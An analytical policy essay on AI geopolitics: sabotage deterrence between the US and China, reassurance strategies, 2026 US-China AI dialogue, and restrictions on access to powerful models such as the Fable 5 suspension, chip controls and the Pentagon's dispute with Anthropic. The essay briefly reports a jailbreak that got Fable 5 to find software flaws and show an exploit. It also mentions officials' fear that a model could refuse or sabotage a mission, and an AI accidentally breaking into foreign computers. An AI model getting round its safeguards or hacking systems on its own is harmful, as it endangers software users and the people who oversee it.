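The most plausible trigger for an attack in *Superintelligence Strategy* is full automation of AI research, which it calls an intelligence recursion. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. But a company could hand over its research to AI one task at a time. A rival would then have to decide whether to attack when AI did half the work or nine tenths of it, and whether to trust its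 own estimate of that share.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the power to demand inspections. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a data centre's code on site and, to protect secrets, report only whether the centre was following the rules. They call this speculative, and both states would have to trust the inspecting system.

Mazarr also thinks a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block an attack meant to stop it. If so, rivals would have to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

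### Whether sabotage would work

An attacker would also have to reach its targets. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this objection by proposing attacks that rely mainly on hacking and insiders, but those methods work only while the rival's security stays poor.

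They estimate that building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders could do so afterwards. These objections to a single giant bunker would be weaker against a project spread over many ordinary sites, if developers learn to train the most advanced models that way.

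Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while states can see each other's projects and interfere with them. Both conditions probably hold while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but either could change.

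They also point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a foreign government to spy on the project and damage it. A developer can hardly aim for that level of security, because every improvement that protects a model from thieves also makes it harder for a rival state to rely on sabotage.

Barnett and Scher compare the standoff with three other arrangements, including a national project, in which the US government races to gain control of AI development worldwide, and a light-touch approach, which leaves development to companies, much as in 2025. They base their ratings of the dangers on judgement rather than measurement.

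| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, the threat of sabotage is safer than a national project in two respects but no less likely to lead to war.

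### Whether sabotage would escalate

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's AI development with near-paranoid attention. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to prevent this. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond at each step of the escalation ladder. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and improve their cyber weapons, so that they would rely less on missiles.

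Covert sabotage is attractive because it is hard to detect. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. But a state learns nothing about its rival's resolve from an attack it does not notice, and it may blame its rival for an accidental failure.

Suppose a rival sabotages 10 per cent of a country's training runs and always succeeds, while 30 per cent of the others fail by accident. Out of 100 runs, 10 fail through sabotage and 27 by accident. If the country retaliated after every failure, it would be wrong almost three times out of four.

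The claim that MAIM is already in force is also hard to test, because successful covert sabotage would look like a disappointing model and successful deterrence would look like a decision not to start a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself observed in 2025 that several of the most powerful companies were already financing attempts to build superintelligence. If the threat of sabotage was meant to discourage them, it had not done so. Mazarr reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

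### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr believes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. He would apply the same Cold War principle to AI by making an attack on it less likely to succeed. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would disperse, conceal and defend data centres and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents. It would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, improve its intelligence on foreign projects, and exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI programmes.

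The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields. He thinks many of its advantages will take years to appear, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where B's chances fall by 5 points a year and B never attacks. If the shift came within a single year, promises and sturdier data centres would do much less to deter B from attacking.

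Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on a particular forecast. It aims to avoid a disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Besides protecting the AI industry, it calls for ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, which might otherwise tempt that adversary into aggression.

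Supporters of resilience and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether states should fortify their data centres. Mazarr argues that strong protection calms both sides because neither can destroy the other's AI in a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protection is destabilising because it could allow a state to finish a bid for dominance undisturbed. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

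The two positions fit different situations. If rival states mainly fear a surprise attack on their AI industry, protecting that industry should reassure them. But if they mainly fear what the leading state will do with superintelligence, that state's new bunkers would give them a reason to attack before the bunkers are finished.

### Reassuring a rival

The country leading in AI could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, and it does not require the leader to stop developing AI. They argue only that restraint is plausible enough to weigh against the United States' other options, not that it is the best one. It would be meant to protect America itself, because a war with a major power would do America great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes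 designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks how restraint might build trust. They accept that restraint probably could not completely reassure China if China were certain that America would soon have a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But China might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is about to get it, or that America would use it to destroy China's independence.

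Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, which makes the combined chance 10 per cent. If American reassurance halved the last figure, the combined chance would fall to 5 per cent. China might well risk a war over a 10 per cent chance but not over a 5 per cent chance, so reassurance could prevent a war even if it didn't fully convince China.

### What would make reassurance credible

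Words alone are weak evidence of a state's intentions, so political scientists look for costly signals. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds. A state can tie its hands by making a promise that would be costly to break. It can incur sunk costs immediately or instalment costs over the following years. It can also incur reducible costs, which it bears in advance but can partly recover later.

All four face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose a government values the reputation it would lose by breaking a public promise at 5, and what it would gain by using a decisive advantage at 100. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break its word. For the promise to be convincing, the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed 100. Ordinary penalties are unlikely to be so large, because voters might not punish a leader for breaking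 a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate. If AI made the country vastly richer, a financial penalty that seems huge today might also become trivial.

The other difficulty is that governments change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. If the American government has a 90 per cent chance of remaining restrained in each four-year presidential term, it has only a 66 per cent chance of remaining restrained for four terms in a row. Great power might also change the aims of the people who hold it. But a rival that expects to catch up within four years needs reassurance for only one term.

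The strongest measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it difficult or impossible to misuse the advantage. In the worked example, such a guarantee would keep B's chance of winning at 50 per cent whatever A built, so B would have no reason to attack.

Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers. Foreign governments would need to check that these limits were real and that Washington could not quietly remove them. Patell and Guest think even a combination of many policies might need technical breakthroughs to be credible in the hardest case. The White House's stated goal of a decisive and enduring AI advantage makes credibility harder to achieve.

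### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

The clearest written commitments date from Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

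In a prepared speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech described one government's hopes for the dialogue, not an agreed text.

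Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but does not mention military decisions. Shortly after the meeting, the United States had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

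The United States, China and Russia also issued a joint written statement that day. The Egyptian news site Elbalad listed nuclear risks, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations among the statement's topics, but not AI.

The pledge about military AI comes from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told journalists the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not explain what they would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep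 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. Either version would permit almost any use of a planning AI, since a general who spent a minute approving an AI-written plan would count as a human involved in the decision.

The incident channel could be more useful, because it deals with a danger both governments share. A country whose training run failed could ask whether the other had sabotaged it, and a country whose AI accidentally broke into foreign computers could explain, before either side retaliated. This would help with misunderstandings but not with the commitment problem, since nothing either government has published limits what it may build or how it may use a lead.

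Bessent said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. According to NDTV, China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month. Trade measures like these are a much less dangerous way for China to resist a growing American lead than sabotaging data centres.

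## How and why access to powerful AI is restricted

American companies and the US government both restricted access to powerful AI in 2026. Either may do so to deny a capability to a rival or to prevent misuse, for example by criminals. A company may also restrict access because it is good for business, and a government may do so to control its suppliers. These motives often appear together.

Decision-makers rarely state all their motives, but each motive would lead to a different kind of restriction.

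| Motive | Who loses access | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a rival | The rival and anyone who might pass the system on | When the rival has something comparable |
| Preventing misuse | Unvetted users of any nationality | When safeguards work or people have repaired the weak points |
| Commercial interest | Competitors and customers who pay too little | When wider sales would earn more |
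| Controlling a supplier | Whoever the government chooses | When the company accepts the government's terms |

### Project Glasswing and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

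Its stated motive was to prevent misuse. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's next steps mostly fit that motive. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it released a public version of its next model, Fable 5, with safeguards. The safeguards on its successor, Fable 5.2, reduce performance very little outside the fields they cover. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

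Anthropic may also have had strategic and commercial motives. In the April announcement, it said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which is an argument for denying rivals access. The project also showed the model to some of the world's largest buyers of software, but commercial interest does not explain the restriction well, because Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use and passed up sales to everyone else.

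In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. The partners' head start therefore helps only with the flaws they can repair in that time. Anthropic says checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for restricting GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated the model at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, so the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only selected users can use its full abilities.

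### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites AI developers to give the US government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and President Trump added that nothing in the scheme authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

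Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5.21 pm on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

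The order followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the report reportedly made the White House worry about China's access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the Commerce Department's letter, which cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The stated motives were therefore to deny rivals access and prevent misuse.

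The order fits neither motive well. It was broader than necessary to deny a rival access, because it treated a British engineer the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. An order meant to prevent misuse would also have covered Americans, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak too.

The evidence of danger was also weak, at least by Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order could not keep that ability from China. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

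The government might reply that it was worried about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably at some point discover a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

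The government therefore gained more control over a supplier, whether or not it intended to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme (S&P Global, 2026).

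It is unclear whether the government can legally use export controls this way. Fable's customers receive its answers but not its parameters. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

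### Controls on advanced chips

The US government has a clearer legal basis for restricting chips. When the Commerce Department introduced its main chip controls on China in October 2022, it said that China used advanced chips to make its military decision-making, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. The rules targeted a particular country, which fitted the stated motive of denying a rival these advantages.

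Later decisions were less consistent. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Trump said the sales would protect national security and support American jobs. But the payment doesn't make the chips less useful to Chinese military planners, so the terms suggest a commercial motive.

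Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China also argue on strategic grounds that the sales give Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei, and that the United States can cut those companies off later. This strategy works only if China lets its companies become dependent on Nvidia, and every chip they receive in the meantime adds to China's computing power.

Enforcement has been uneven as well. The export control bureau added nobody to its blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from a Washington think tank cited by S&P Global. It also asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. In November 2026 the department tightened the chip rules again.

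The Biden administration had also planned a rule to control exports of model parameters and cap chip exports by country. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, saying it had stifled innovation. A year later, the department had no export category for AI models and had to improvise one for Fable and Mythos. For two weeks in June, British engineers could not use Fable 5, while American policy still let approved Chinese companies buy H200 chips.

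### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Anthropic had a $200 million contract but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

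On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

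The government's stated motive was to have AI that would not refuse at a critical moment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the Department of War that a possible operation would violate the company's terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

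Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, a judge in California set aside the designation under one law because that law requires an adversary who means harm, whereas Anthropic had only enforced its contract in good faith. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

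Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

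The government's later actions suggest that it mainly wanted control over its supplier. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products elsewhere. The Air Force told contractors to remove those products and then suspended the instruction. Officials who expected Claude to sabotage operations would be unlikely to have accepted its continued use, although replacing a widely used system also takes time.

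Seventeen former national security officials call the designation a pretext. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they note that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. The appeals court found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, had caused the ban.

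### Depending on access that someone else owns

A government that uses a company's model depends on that company even if the model runs on the government's own computers. The company cannot switch off a copy on an isolated military network, but the copy will still refuse requests that the company trained it to refuse. The copy also becomes outdated quickly as newer models come out.

A planning AI's refusal could affect the plan itself. The system might help a military staff with supply routes but not with choosing targets, or it might stop halfway through planning a blockade. If it refused during a crisis, the staff would have to finish the work by hand or switch to a less familiar system.

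The government can put strong pressure on a company, but doing so can also harm the government itself. Bove reports that federal agencies were among the users that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, so the order against foreigners had probably cut them off too. The Pentagon likewise made it harder for itself to use a model that its own intelligence agency wanted.

A government with several suppliers would be better protected if one refused a request. Elbaum wrote in June that the Pentagon had agreements with leading developers to run their models on classified networks physically separated from other networks. If each supplier independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing an important use in a given year, the risk of having no system for that use would fall from 10 per cent with one supplier to 0.1 per cent with three.

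The real risk would be higher, because the companies might all object to the same use, such as autonomous weapons. Switching also takes time if staff have built their data and procedures around one model. The Pentagon would have to keep a second system ready and let officers practise with it, which costs money even if no company refuses a request.

AI developers also depend on the government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could turn off the company's models whenever it liked. A company in this position has reason to agree to many government requests, even those it could successfully challenge in court. The former officials warn that developers may also stop building safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes.

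### A period of exclusive use for the military

Elbaum's proposal would give the Pentagon access to the best models before anyone else without taking over the companies that make them. The Pentagon would station staff inside AI companies, where they could learn about new abilities months before release. When they saw an important advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use. The National Security Council would give legal cover for the delay by designating the model a matter of "strategic overmatch", and the Pentagon would pay the company for lost revenue.

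Elbaum would delay the release of a model because it is useful, with the open aim of denying it to a rival. Companies already delay models, but they do so when they consider them dangerous. He presents the executive order of 2 June as a precedent, though its purpose is to protect computer networks.

The table shows how long the Pentagon's staff would have a model to themselves if the Pentagon needed seven months to put it into service, as it did with ChatGPT, and a rival needed four months after the public release to copy it.

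| Period of exclusive use | Rival also needs seven months to field it | Rival needs four months to field it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| 30 days | 5 months | 2 months |
| 90 days | 7 months | 4 months |

Each month that a model's release is delayed adds a month of exclusive use, which matters most to an army that adopts AI slowly. But this holds only if every leading company waits. If one of them released a comparable model during the exclusive period, the rival could copy that one instead.

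Companies would have good reason to refuse to delay every model's release by 90 days. The public versions would always be 90 days older than necessary, although each would still be the company's newest for four to six months because its successor would be late too. In early December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one, so American companies would lose nearly all of their lead in the civilian market. They might keep some of it if the delay also slowed Chinese developers by making them wait longer to copy American models.

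Companies feel strongly about delay. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. Elbaum acknowledges that companies could lose staff and customers to competitors who did not have to wait. His proposed payment would cover the lost revenue, but compensating a company for customers who never came back would be harder.

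### Bostrom on openness

Elbaum wants to lengthen leads, whereas Bostrom examined what happens when developers shorten them by sharing their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he concluded that sharing is mostly beneficial in the short term because more people can use and improve the technology. Sharing also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits for itself.

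In the longer term, sharing source code and research could tighten the competition to build advanced AI and leave less time for safety work. Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods and being open about one's goals, by contrast, were probably good in both the short and the long term. He called his analysis preliminary, and thought that whether sharing source code and research is desirable might depend on how much weight one gives to people alive today, who would benefit from getting AI sooner, compared with future generations.

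Bostrom considers a longer lead useful because it leaves time for caution. Elbaum would use most of a three-month lead to put the model into military service, which would leave less time for caution, although he also wants automatic tests to catch new faults after each update.

Restricting access may also make a rival more hostile. In the earlier example from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. A period of exclusive use that raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the safety level to 0.6. If it also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would remain at 0.4.

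Project Glasswing partly avoids this choice. Anthropic restricted access to the model but reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, so anyone who installs the fixes benefits, including users in China.

### What restriction costs

Outsiders test a restricted model less. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass, and the government knew about it within three days of the release. Far fewer people would be looking for mistakes in a planning AI that only one headquarters could use, and these mistakes can be as subtle as those in the Air Force's trials.

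Restrictions also harm allies. Axios reports that the June order weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. When Fable 5 returned, many of Anthropic's international Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. An allied government that has lost a system overnight has reason to keep a second one, and a Chinese open-weight model has the advantage that Washington cannot switch it off. The United States could then lose influence over the allies whose support it most wants.

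Rivals may infer a threat even from a defensive programme. In April, Chinese officials could read that an American company had a model, Mythos, that could find flaws in every major operating system, and that the company was discussing its "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the US government. They could not test Mythos themselves, so they had to guess what it could do. A cautious government would assume the worst, especially after reports that the National Security Agency had tested the model's potential to break into foreign networks.

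Rivals can get similar abilities through distillation, theft, rented chips or their own research. Restrictions therefore delay rivals more often than they stop them, and the delay has to outweigh the restrictions' drawbacks.

Safeguards on American models may have limited what rivals can learn about hacking from the models' answers. This is one possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models in the joint British and American cybersecurity test. Nobody has restricted answers about planning in the same way, so a rival with access to the public version of Fable can learn from its answers about an army's routes or a negotiator's offers.
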